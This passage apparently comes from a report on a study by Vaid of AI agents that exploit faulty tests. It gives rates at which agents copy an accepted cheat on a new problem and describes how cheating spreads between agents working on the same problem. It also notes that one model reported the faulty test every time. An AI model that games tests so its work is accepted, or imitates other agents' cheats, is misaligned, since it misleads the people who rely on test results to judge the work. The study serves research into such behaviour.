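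The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixture of models could therefore help if at least one reports the fault and the others see the report early enough.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start on a real platform. Cheating also spread much less from one problem to another. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% for fresh agents that had only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents observed on a second problem cheated. But a search on Stack Overflow for Agents brings together agents with the same problem,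 and Vaid found that cheating spreads most easily between such agents.
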